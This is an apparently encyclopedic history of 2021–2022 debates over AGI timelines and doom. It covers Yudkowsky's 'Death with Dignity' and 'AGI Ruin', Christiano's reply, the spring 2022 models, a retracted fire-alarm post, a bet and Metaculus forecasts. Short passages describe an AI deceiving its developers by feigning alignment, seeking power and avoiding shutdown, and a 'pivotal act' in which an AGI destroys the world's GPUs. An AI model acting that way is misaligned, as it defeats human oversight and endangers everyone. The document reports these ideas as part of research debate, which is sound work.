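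Ngo was more hopeful because he expected AI to automate one task after another for some time before anyone built a dangerous general agent. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's summary of two of the exchanges, reconstructs his argument that this would give governments time to see convincing examples of misalignment, and that America and China could then stop everyone else from building such agents. In this reconstruction, that would take about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be such a long, prosperous period, though he did not think any single principle ruled it out. He also thought governments would handle AI badly, citing their response to COVID-19.

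In 2017 Yudkowsky embarrassed a panel by asking for the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. Answering a similar question in the conversation with Ngo, he said the least impressive technology he was confident nobody would have before the end of the world was a way to copy and paste a strawberry. This prediction concerns the order of events and doesn't give a year.

### Yudkowsky's attack on Cotra's method

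Yudkowsky came closest to discussing dates on 1 December 2021, when he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote it mainly as a series of imaginary conversations. In the first, set in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec announces that he projects strong AI for around 2010 in his book *Mind Children*. A fictional Eliezer, who reasons like the real one but doesn't know what happened later, tells him that the future is famously hard to predict. Later, a character called OpenPhil defends Cotra's report.

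Yudkowsky's main objection was that the amount of computation in biology has no known connection to the amount AGI will need. He argued that nobody can work out the second figure without knowing how to build AGI, and by then it will be nearly finished. A brain and a computer program may do the same job so differently that knowing how much computation one uses tells us almost nothing about how much the other needs. Earlier forecasters had started from the computation in a single brain, while Cotra's model, as Yudkowsky described it, required ten trillion times as much. He took this as a sign that people could get almost any answer by choosing a different biological quantity.

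OpenPhil replies that the estimate can still serve as a soft upper limit, because AGI will come sooner if a new method is more efficient than today's. OpenPhil also says that the same calculation would have given a date around 2050 in earlier years too, which suggests that the estimate is at least stable. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another such estimate showing that AGI is 30 years away.

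Yudkowsky then refused to offer a better estimate. He thought it safe to predict that people would build AGI eventually, because brains prove that the problem has a solution and researchers keep making progress. But he argued that people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Nobody who predicted nuclear weapons, for example, had predicted them for 1945. He also thought that naming particular years harmed clear thinking, and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He worried, too, that thinking about timelines was bad for people's mental health. But he acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

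If nobody can time AGI, it's hard to see how Yudkowsky could know that Cotra's dates were too late. He noticed this while writing the dialogue, and separated his claim that the biological estimate was uninformative from his claim that his own model, which he did not set out, happened to suggest earlier dates. A person can reasonably know the direction of an error without knowing its size. But Cotra had published every assumption, so readers could change one and see the effect, as Kokotajlo had done. They couldn't do that with Yudkowsky's intuition, and could only score it afterwards by whether AGI came before 2050.

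Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread how Open Philanthropy used the model. It was for "bounding, not pinpointing", as Karnofsky put it in the title of another post. If the methods of 2020 would work given enough computation, and somebody would probably be able to afford that computation this century, then transformative AI was likely to arrive by the end of the century. A cleverer method would only bring it forward, so the model did not depend on researchers using the 2020 methods. This is a good defence of Karnofsky's claim about the century, but it is less helpful for anyone who wanted to know whether to expect AGI in 2030 or 2050, because an upper limit gives little indication of how much earlier AGI might arrive.

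On LessWrong, one commenter agreed with the OpenPhil character and argued that the median of 2050 was probably too late, for the reasons in Kokotajlo's post about computing power. A forecaster who objected to the biological comparisons could drop them, keep Cotra's trends in prices and spending, and make a different guess about how much computation AGI would need. Another commenter said that this missed Yudkowsky's point, because nobody had any basis for that guess. The underlying disagreement was about whether experience with GPT-3 and similar systems provided one. Kokotajlo thought it did, because these systems improved predictably as they grew. A forecaster who expected AGI to come from a very different method would learn much less from them.

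Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviewed the argument for a wider audience. He noted that Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did but gave few numbers. The closest thing to a number he could find was a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, which he described as even odds on 2030. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that a timeline centred on the 2050s was no longer plausible, although most of the assumptions Cotra's critics had attacked had turned out to be right.

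## What did "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" say openly?

In 2022 Yudkowsky published two posts explaining why he expected AI to kill everyone. In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" (1 April), he declared that humanity was almost certain not to survive and argued that people should be able to say so. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (5 June), he listed his reasons, which concern how hard alignment is and how soon rivals will catch up with whoever builds AGI first. Neither post gives a date for AGI or a probability of AGI by any year.

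### Dignity and the odds of survival

Yudkowsky began "Death with Dignity" by calling it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve alignment, or even try very hard. He wrote that MIRI had failed and that Christiano's proposals had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. Chris Olah was trying to work out what happens inside trained models, but Yudkowsky expected this to produce, at best, a speculative warning that some system might be planning to deceive its operators. He predicted that managers would ask what they could do about it, nobody would know, and the managers would carry on because the warning might be wrong and other companies were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

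People who believe humanity's chance of survival is roughly zero may stop trying, since doubling that chance would still leave it roughly zero. Yudkowsky suggested that they instead aim to help humanity "die with dignity", which he defined as a gain in humanity's log odds of survival.

A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking the base-2 logarithm turns each doubling of the odds into one unit. Going from 1% to 2% almost exactly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98, and going from 50% to 67% doubles them from 1:1 to 2:1. Yudkowsky therefore counts the two improvements as equal, although the first adds one percentage point and the second adds 17. Getting from 1% to 50% takes between six and seven doublings.

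Measuring the chance of survival in log odds changes how the work feels but not which plan is best, because the plan with the higher probability of survival also has the higher log odds. A researcher who could at most raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% can think of that as a whole unit of progress instead of nothing. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where a given effort raises the probability most. He was now taking some time off.

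Yudkowsky didn't say how low he thought the chance of survival had fallen, and he had been just as vague about dates. He wrote "0%" more than once, and one reader complained of having no idea whether this meant 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, took it to mean a chance too small to estimate well, which might stay below 10% even after a lot of progress. Bensinger would have been shocked to learn that Yudkowsky meant one in a billion.

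The only hint about timing is sarcastic. Near the end, he remarks that lots of very serious people will tell you AGI is thirty years away, which is plenty of time, and that readers who find this persuasive will be happier believing it. He evidently expected AGI sooner, but he had already conceded this in December, so readers learned almost nothing new about his timelines.

### Should people say it?

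Much of "Death with Dignity" is an imaginary question-and-answer session. One questioner proposes lying to keep everyone calm, which would also bring in money from supporters who still had hope. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. If an unexpected chance of survival appeared, they would need help from the people they had deceived, who would have no reason to believe them.

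Another questioner asked whether it is unwise to speak plainly when doing so may drive fools to desperation. Yudkowsky replied that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that it hadn't particularly worked, and that there were "no plans left to avoid disrupting". He accepted that some listeners might do unhelpful things, but still thought humanity came closer to surviving if people could discuss the danger than if they kept silent for fear of being overheard.

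Unlike the argument about lying, the argument about panic depends on Yudkowsky's pessimism. Someone who thinks a quiet plan has an even chance of working still has reason to fear that panic would ruin it. Yudkowsky also considered only frightened listeners, not the ambitious ones that the race argument for silence is about.

Yudkowsky asked members of the community to be candid, chiefly with one another, and he wrote in a vocabulary that few outsiders would follow. He did not ask for a public campaign. When a questioner offered to go through the streets wailing about doom, he said no, arguing that people would then associate a true belief with those who can't control their emotions.

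### Which parts were a joke

The last questioner in "Death with Dignity" notices the date and asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. Pressed further, he says the only way to decide what to believe is to work out what is true. Some readers thought he was deliberately letting anyone who would find the truth too upsetting treat the post as a joke, while others were confused.

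Bensinger explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares had both read and endorsed, that only the title of "Death with Dignity" and its answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. The title was a joke because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy. The rest was sincere, he said, and no more exaggerated than Yudkowsky's posts usually were. Yudkowsky had already recommended "trying to die with more dignity" in earnest in the private chat of September 2021, as preparation for some unforeseen piece of luck.

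Bensinger then addressed what readers might infer from the title. He confirmed that the people with the most say over MIRI's research thought the chance of success very low and would make decisions accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up, that it would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved, or that its staff had to think in terms of dignity. The pessimism was not entirely new. In 2014 the *Financial Times* had reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He later became more hopeful for a time, after a conference whose cooperative mood impressed him, and then less hopeful again.

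It was also false that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. As evidence, Bensinger cited the informal survey that Karnofsky had used the year before, and listed the answers from MIRI: 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. Extinction would count, but so might a wonderful future that could have been far better, so the answers aren't simply estimates of the probability of extinction. One respondent complained about this ambiguity, while another, who answered 96%, plainly had "instant death" in mind.

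Only five of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey are known to have answered, so their answers are weak evidence of the average view there. But the five did disagree with each other. The most hopeful gave a 34% chance of avoiding such a loss and the least hopeful 2%, a gap of between four and five doublings on Yudkowsky's scale. All five put the chance of the loss well above 30%, the median for everyone who replied.

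The reader whose questions had prompted Bensinger's comment still complained that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme conclusion without explaining what had changed his mind. The reader also objected that Yudkowsky had dismissed most other alignment research without telling the researchers what to do instead, and that some of them felt "hung out to dry". Bensinger objected to requiring more justification from pessimists than from optimists, since both make claims about the world. The reader agreed, and said the problem was the missing reasoning. MIRI had published a great deal of reasoning in the conversations of late 2021, but few people had read them all.

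### Playing to your outs

A LessWrong user called AI_WAIFU began a reply to "Death with Dignity" with an expletive. They wrote that trying to help humanity die with dignity felt the same as giving up, whatever the odds, and that they would not fight as hard for it. Another reader said the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping with it. But a third said the prospect of dying soon made them more inclined to leave a well-paid job and look for a way to prevent the catastrophe. Bensinger thought that people's minds differ and that each person should use whichever attitude works.

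The distress people reported in April 2022 can't all be attributed to Yudkowsky. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) recalls that "a few events" that month made many people much more pessimistic. Its author had posted a shorter guide on 13 April 2022, advising them to be gentle with themselves and to avoid acting rashly.

Within days of "Death with Dignity", Jeffrey Ladish (2022) offered a different slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering call the draws that could still win them a losing game "outs". A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will nearly always lose anyway. That player does better to work out which cards could still win the game, assume that one of them will come, and play accordingly. Ladish considered Yudkowsky's strategy identical to his own but objected to the connotations of "dying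 with dignity". When he searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill people ending their lives, and he wanted one that suggested someone still trying to win.

Several people replied that the analogy fails because a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. For example, a person who sees buying time as the only hope might do something drastic to slow AI research, unknowingly assuming that nobody had a better idea. Another commenter expected that a hundred people following Ladish's advice without a common leader would undermine each other's efforts.

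Ladish had already warned against crazy or violent plans, and against acting as if some convenient but unlikely assumption were true. His critics doubted that a warning was enough. One pointed out that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem, so the harm from even a few readers inspired to act badly could outweigh the good from many inspired to act well. Ladish accepted the concern but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tended to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. His example is not very reassuring, because the attack killed more than a dozen people.

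The best defence of Yudkowsky's wording came from a commenter under *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, who argued that people can judge dignity more finely than probability. A researcher who thinks two plans each have about a 0% chance of saving the world can often still tell which is more dignified. Most people also take dignity to include not doing anything rash. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* similarly argued that aiming for dignity distorts a person's judgement less than aiming for survival, while acknowledging that much of the community thought Yudkowsky's post was bad.

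The choice of slogan depends on whether more harm will come from people giving up or from people acting recklessly. Ladish thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation, but Ladish admitted he didn't know how large the effect was. His critics also had no estimate of how many people would turn to dangerous schemes.

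### A document from 2017

MIRI published *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) on 30 May 2022, between the two posts. Yudkowsky had written it in November 2017 to answer an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI edited it only lightly and included repeated reminders of its age.

Yudkowsky's six requirements were trustworthy leadership, the ability to keep research secret, protection against spies, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard alignment is, and enough resources to stay ahead. Secrecy and resources mattered because he expected a dangerous period of at least a year when the project would have an AGI that it couldn't yet use safely. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. Even if just the main ideas leaked, he thought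 a rival might build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. An adequate project therefore needed to be about two years ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky was blunt about people and companies. He wrote that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been trying to build up a lead until Elon Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race", a reference to the founding of OpenAI. He thought neither company understood alignment nearly well enough. Such remarks could offend people whose cooperation MIRI might one day need, which is a reason for discretion unrelated to information hazards.

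When a reader congratulated MIRI on publishing something it had once felt unable to share, Bensinger explained that staff had wanted to release the document for years but had never produced a revised version they liked. He therefore proposed publishing the original, and Yudkowsky agreed. He added that MIRI was making a general effort to share its thinking. It had become less sure what to do about AI and more convinced that candid discussion would help. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time for this because they were no longer focusing on their own alignment research.

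MIRI was now more open about its opinions on the danger, but not necessarily about its technical work. In the document it was sharing, Yudkowsky insisted that a responsible project must guard its code and capability insights. In the 2021 chat, he had still wanted to run machine-learning experiments without publishing them.

### Why Yudkowsky published a list he disliked

Yudkowsky had tried several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone. Readers had different reasons for thinking it would not, and some were angry if he didn't deal with theirs first. So he gave up and published "AGI Ruin", which he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He wasn't happy with it, but the alternative was to publish nothing. He also complained that nobody else had written such a list in the five years or so he had been busy with other things, and took this as a bad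 sign for the field.

Yudkowsky wrote the 43 points of "AGI Ruin" for people who already knew the basic arguments. He assumed that readers accepted "orthogonality", the idea that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give a system reason to gain power and avoid being switched off.

Yudkowsky set a modest bar for "alignment" in "AGI Ruin". He would accept a powerful AGI that a developer could get to carry out one very large task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't think alignment was impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. But they would have to succeed without that textbook or the century of failed attempts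 that would go into writing it.

### One try and a two-year lead

Engineers usually solve hard problems by building something, watching it fail and trying again. Yudkowsky argued that they can't do this with an AI capable of killing everyone, because if it is misaligned, nobody will be left to try again. He called the first attempt at operating such a system the "first critical try". Researchers can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but what they learn may not apply to a system with abilities and options that the weaker ones never had.

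"AGI Ruin" gives deception as an example. An AI has to be fairly capable already to fool its developers by pretending to be aligned. If this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the problems of superintelligence will show up only after it, when good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence of good intentions.

Yudkowsky doubted that alignment would carry over mainly because training acts on what a system does, and systems with very different goals can behave identically during training. Natural selection shaped humans only by how many descendants they left, yet when humans became intelligent enough to invent contraception, they used it. Their abilities carried over to completely new circumstances, including the Moon, but the "goal" of having as many descendants as possible did not. He expected the same to happen with AI. One objection is that evolution may not resemble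 neural network training closely enough for the comparison to hold. Yudkowsky anticipated this and replied that evolution was the only case anyone had seen of such a process producing general intelligence.

Yudkowsky argued that a cautious developer can't avoid the danger by waiting, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the strongest groups agreed to hold back, he thought, weaker ones would still get there eventually. Only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would prevent that.

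Yudkowsky didn't show how he arrived at a two-year gap between the leader and its rivals. Elsewhere in the list he puts the gap at six months, a year or three years, and in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the 2021 chat, he put it at three months or two years. The figure is best read as a guess that the lead will be too short for a long research programme.

The leading group must therefore use its lead to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky called an action that would do this a "pivotal act". His example was having an AGI build microscopic machines that burn all the world's GPUs. He said he did not advocate this. He chose it because it slightly overstated the power a pivotal act would require, and because the acts he considered realistic were too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss.

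Yudkowsky thought that no AI too weak to be dangerous could perform a pivotal act. Stopping every rival takes a lot of power, he argued, and if there were an easy way to do it, people could already do it without AI. He gave the example of a sponge, which is safe, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook from destroying the world six months later. In his view, the leading group therefore needs a system powerful enough to be lethal, and has to align it on the first attempt, before the others catch up.

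The argument that no weak act will be enough is less secure than the rest, because it relies partly on nobody having found one. Yudkowsky also assumes that one project will be far enough ahead to act alone. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that many alignment researchers expected AI to improve more gradually, with no project gaining a huge lead and smaller disasters serving as warnings. On that view, people would reduce the danger through many separate efforts, such as better supervision of the systems they already had.

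Some of the old restraint was still evident in the same discussion. One participant had avoided talking about pivotal acts partly because "the Bad Guys will Get Ideas", and partly because they assumed people with more mathematical ability were considering the subject in private. Another replied that this kind of caution had done more harm than good, and recommended starting with private conversations among friends and moving towards public posts if no strong reason for secrecy emerged. Pace had complained in 2019 of deference like the first participant's.

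### A time limit without a date

Yudkowsky's two years begin when the first group becomes able to build a dangerous AGI, and he did not say when that would be. His argument about rivals would be the same whether that happened in 2030 or 2080. His argument about the next *N* years in the 2021 chat also left the date open.

But he also claimed that humanity was not on course to solve these problems in time. That claim depends on how much time is left, and he discussed only the speed of the research. In his view the field was making no real progress and couldn't have recognised it anyway, because most researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed. He thought another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. If he is right, an extra thirty years of the same work would hardly help, and the date of AGI doesn't matter much. But the date matters a great deal if alignment research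 does gradually accumulate, and "AGI Ruin" gives readers no way to estimate when AGI will arrive.

Bensinger gave part of the missing premise in a comment under *Six Dimensions*. He wrote that MIRI's existing research projects were still producing results, but that his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped focusing on them because they thought AGI would come too soon for work at that pace to matter. He gave no number for how soon, and he noted that neither of them had checked his wording.

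"AGI Ruin" explains why AGI would be dangerous once it existed. An engineer would learn little from it about how to make a more powerful system, so its explanations are not the kind that Taylor's acquaintance had wanted to keep quiet in 2019.

### Christiano's reply

Two weeks later Christiano responded with his own numbered list, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He was one of the few alignment researchers whose work Yudkowsky took seriously, and he had spent part of the previous autumn arguing against Yudkowsky, so his agreement carries more weight than a follower's would.

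Christiano agreed that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe could plausibly exist soon. He also thought there probably wouldn't be a strong consensus about this until such systems already posed a significant existential risk every year. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2017, and Christiano used the same image of a fire alarm. He added that even if everyone agreed about the danger, the world might well respond in a useless way. He thought most people greatly overestimated how long it would take to go from AI having a large effect on the world to the world becoming unrecognisable. He expected this to take years rather than decades, and thought it might take only months.

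Christiano's first disagreement was about the critical try. He accepted that people must align the first truly dangerous system correctly, but accused Yudkowsky of moving from this to the much stronger claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. He argued that researchers can study small-scale examples of misalignment and test their methods on them, as in other sciences, but lack pressure to do so because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

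He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many ways, such as by speeding up alignment research or demonstrating convincingly how an unaligned system behaves, so no single action had to be decisive. He thought that searching for a decisive action gave people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do. More generally, he thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but asserted conclusions far more confidently than his arguments justified.

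Yudkowsky's list had made this kind of reply possible, because critics could accept one numbered claim and dispute the next. His intuition about timelines gave them little to respond to. Christiano was hardly more specific about timing. He agreed that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, but didn't say which years he had in mind or how likely he thought it was.

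## How did new AI models in spring 2022 change what people posted?

While LessWrong users were arguing about "Death with Dignity" in the spring of 2022, AI companies released several new models in quick succession. Forum writers who thought AGI might be near cited five in particular:

- DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model, on 29 March. It outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same amount of computation, because DeepMind had trained it on more than four times as much text. Readers concluded that companies had been wasting computing power and could get better models just by changing the balance.
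- Google announced PaLM, a much larger language model, on 4 April. It could explain jokes and work through problems in several steps, which readers took as a sign that making models bigger was still adding abilities.
- Google's robotics researchers presented SayCan at the same time. A language model suggests the next step in a chore, and a second program estimates which steps the robot can actually carry out. Readers saw a way to turn a program that predicts text into one that acts.
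- OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, which draws detailed pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April. Readers took it as evidence that progress was just as fast outside language.
- DeepMind presented Gato on 12 May. A single network played video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, so it looked like a small, early version of a general system.

The first four came out within nine days. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that announcements tend to cluster before big conferences. Another couldn't find a deadline that explained this cluster, although submissions to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, opened that week. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore have come from the academic calendar.

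### The call for a fire alarm

By 8 April a LessWrong user had posted *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The author, who added "[RETRACTED]" to the title later, estimated a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was only three to seven years away. In an earlier version, the author had called it "quite likely" that a fast takeoff had begun and that AGI was two to five years away. When readers questioned this, the author conceded that "fast takeoff" was the wrong term, since AI was not yet rapidly improving itself.

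The author's evidence was a week's worth of papers, including PaLM, SayCan and Socratic Models. Socratic Models was a Google method for making models of language, images and sound work together by exchanging text. The author thought these papers contained a large part of what was needed to build a system that planned in the real world the way AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, planned on a board. The author thought joining the parts would almost certainly not work immediately, but gave it a better than 30% chance of working after about five years of research by many groups.

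The rest summarized the usual case for worrying about AI, including the point about trial and error that Yudkowsky would make in "AGI Ruin" two months later. The author offered $1,000 to anyone who raised an objection to this reasoning that nobody had already refuted.

The author argued that effective altruism's leaders should switch to short timelines together and begin a campaign to persuade AI experts, with the aim of restricting the use of computing power. They would have to start within weeks or months, in the author's view. The post had first called for "mass public advocacy", but the author narrowed this to experts after a commenter objected that public opinion changes slowly. The author also wondered whether Karnofsky was the person who could raise the alarm. A commenter replied that he had a conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of the AI company Anthropic.

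### What the author would not explain

A reader asked why the recent papers were so important. The author claimed not to have time to write an explanation. The reader didn't believe this, given the stakes, and pointed out that the whole movement would need to see the evidence before changing its strategy.

The author then called the matter "a bit of an infohazard" and gave only a hint. It asked readers to imagine a version of EfficientZero that planned in language, and to consider which of the necessary parts researchers had not recently shown to work. EfficientZero had learned to play video games from about two hours of experience by building a model of each game and planning with it. The author refused to explain how to overcome its limitations, saying this would give irresponsible readers a research plan. Another user said that the author should have consulted the moderators before posting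 even this much, since deleting it now would only attract attention.

This is the same argument for secrecy that Taylor had attacked in 2019. The author gave a forecast and a warning but withheld some of the technical reasons, so readers who weren't already convinced had little evidence to judge them by. The author accepted this and said the post was meant to help coordinate people who already agreed.

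### Objections and a retraction

Someone who spent time around effective altruism's leaders was also upset by the week's progress and offered to advocate for any strategy that seemed likely to work, but the author hadn't proposed one. This person feared that the movement would use up its influence on a complicated scheme with no real chance of working, and lose its ability to think carefully in the process.

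Another commenter worried that if the alarm succeeded, governments would rush out badly targeted bans to look as if they were doing everything possible. In the commenter's view, these bans would move power from researchers to agencies that effective altruists had no control over. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2016. The post's author agreed that this was a real risk and urged people to coordinate before acting on their own.

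Commenters also doubted that anyone could enforce limits on computing power. The author thought it would be enough to convince the American and Chinese governments and a few others, because everyone else would then struggle to buy chips. The author wrote that with supply-chain monitoring and a strong social stigma against the work, we could "buy ourselves a decade easily". Critics replied that nine countries have nuclear weapons despite decades of inspections, and that nuclear inspectors at least have physical materials to track. The author answered that nobody gains by building something that will kill them. But countries do gain from powerful systems that are just short of that dangerous, and when a critic asked how anyone would know where the line was, the author offered no test.

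Commenters also raised the argument that speaking openly would fuel a race to build AI. One expected Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to respond to an alarm by calling for faster development. Another feared that people would come to believe that AI might transform civilisation within ten years without also believing that alignment is very hard. The author replied that the best AI researchers already knew about AI's potential and everyone else soon would, so it made sense to tell them that alignment is very hard. But the author then added that it was "undoubtedly the better choice" to express no public opinion on timelines while acting on one's private view.

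The author had also claimed that there was no danger of crying wolf, because within three years AI would have changed society so visibly that nobody would lose credibility. The harshest critic in the thread replied that many things change society, which is very different from a 30% chance of catastrophe. Since the author hadn't named any event that would settle the question, they could claim to have been basically right whatever happened. The critic put the chance that a fast takeoff was under way at less than 1%.

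Other readers thought the evidence was weak. One argued that current networks couldn't learn certain kinds of algorithm. The networks failed at arithmetic with longer numbers than they had seen in training, and GPT-3 was not much better at this than GPT-2. The same reader didn't know how hard this would be to fix, and thought a single paper might solve it. Another noted that the new systems learned their abilities from human text and might never gain skills that people hadn't demonstrated.

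Readers were divided. At one point 124 votes had produced a score of 117, while a typical LessWrong post with that many votes would have scored about 250.

On 10 April the author retracted the call, calling the post "rash and ill-conceived" and an expression of exasperation at the news. An alarm was unlikely to produce the careful, concerted effort needed. It was also unclear whether an AGI built from these parts could improve itself very quickly, which had been the main reason for an alarm. But the author stood by the probability of roughly human-level AGI. The objections about plans or regulation gave the author no reason to change that forecast, and the objections to the evidence evidently had not persuaded them.

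### A bet on seven milestones

On 9 April, the day before the retraction, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against the fire-alarm author's view. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu were worried that effective altruism's leaders would do something hasty. They listed seven events:

1. An AI system scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects.
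2. A company uses more than 10^30 operations to train a single model, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
3. A system scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
4. A system solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt.
5. A system wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
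6. A robot handles the dishes from start to finish, including unloading the dishwasher and stacking the cupboard, without breaking any and in less than 120% of the time a person takes.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these events happened by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, they wanted the other side to stake three times as much as they did. To expect a profit, a taker therefore had to think there was more than a 50% chance of two or more events by 2026, or more than a 75% chance by 2030.

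Critics immediately pointed out that these odds did not contradict the claim they were supposed to test. A person could give dangerous AI a 30% chance within seven years and sensibly refuse a bet that required 75%. Barnett answered that the events in the bet fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give those events a much higher chance. He said he would be baffled if AGI arrived while computers still couldn't drive or wash dishes. The fire-alarm author, who joined the discussion, could imagine that happening. Software that was superb at programming might become dangerous with only a slightly better grasp of the physical world than existing systems had, and so might still be unable to drive or handle objects.

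People also had financial reasons to refuse. Money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the payout, and staking three dollars to win one by 2030 returns about 4% a year. Several people suggested using the terms of Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, in which the optimist pays at the start and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives. People's reluctance to accept the bet is therefore weak evidence of how sincerely they believed in short timelines.

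Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500. The fire-alarm author called the offer much more constructive than their own post and thought they would accept the 2026 version, though the only results they expected with any confidence were those on MMLU and APPS.

Other readers accused Barnett and Besiroglu of having short timelines themselves, since offering even odds on such achievements by 2026 implies very fast progress. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between AI passing tests and AI transforming the economy. He even expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at its odds, any chance of winning above 25% would put him ahead on average. He and Besiroglu both conceded before the end of 2023. The bet was about how soon AI would pass certain tests, and people who agreed about that could still disagree by decades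 about when it would change the world. But it gave readers seven specific things to watch for, which the fire-alarm post had not.

### The forecast on Metaculus

Early in the fire-alarm thread, a sceptic said that the new models had hardly changed the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions. The forecasts changed a great deal within days of that comment.

The relevant question was when someone would publicly demonstrate "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that could pass a kind of Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and play a video game, among other things. A system could do all this and still be unable to do most human work. A separate question with harder criteria had a later predicted date.

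Another participant in the thread reported that the median had moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week. On 12 April, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) put the median at 2036. Leong called this simply AGI, but the date fits the easier question, because the harder one stood at 2045 eight days later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander reported a drop to 2033, the sharpest in the question's two-year history. A blogger added new Metaculus readings to New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) for the rest of the year.

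| Date in 2022 | Median forecast for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early April | 2043, then 2039 |
| 12 April | 2036 |
| 18 April | 2033 |
| 19 April | November 2032, then June 2032 |
| 21 April | January 2032 |
| 19 June | January 2029 |
| 3 July | March 2029 |
| 9 December | October 2027 |

Alexander connected the April drop in the forecast with DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, but doubted that they justified it. They seemed to him no more important than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. He found it odd that these three should have halved the predicted time remaining. He also pointed out that the forecast had already been at 2033 in 2020 before drifting later.

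Alexander suspected that forecasters might be reacting to each other, and he worried about an information cascade in an insular group. Many of those who predicted AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, where "Death with Dignity" had just frightened people without adding any information about when AGI would arrive. Alexander admitted to being "kind of panicky" himself. Pace had described the danger of such a cascade in 2019.

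The way Metaculus calculated its median made such a cascade easier. The site gave more weight to recent predictions, so the median could change substantially once the number of new predictions reached about the square root of the number of forecasters. For this question, which had 298 forecasters, that was about 18. The displayed median didn't favour people with good records, and nobody had to stake money. The commenter who explained this called it basically a poll.

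Still, the date was three years earlier by June, after Gato, and stayed there into July. If panic had been the only cause, the date would probably have drifted back as people calmed down. Gato may have mattered because the question required one system to do several unrelated things. The harder question was much less stable. Its median was June 2036 at one point in July and July 2043 at one point in September.

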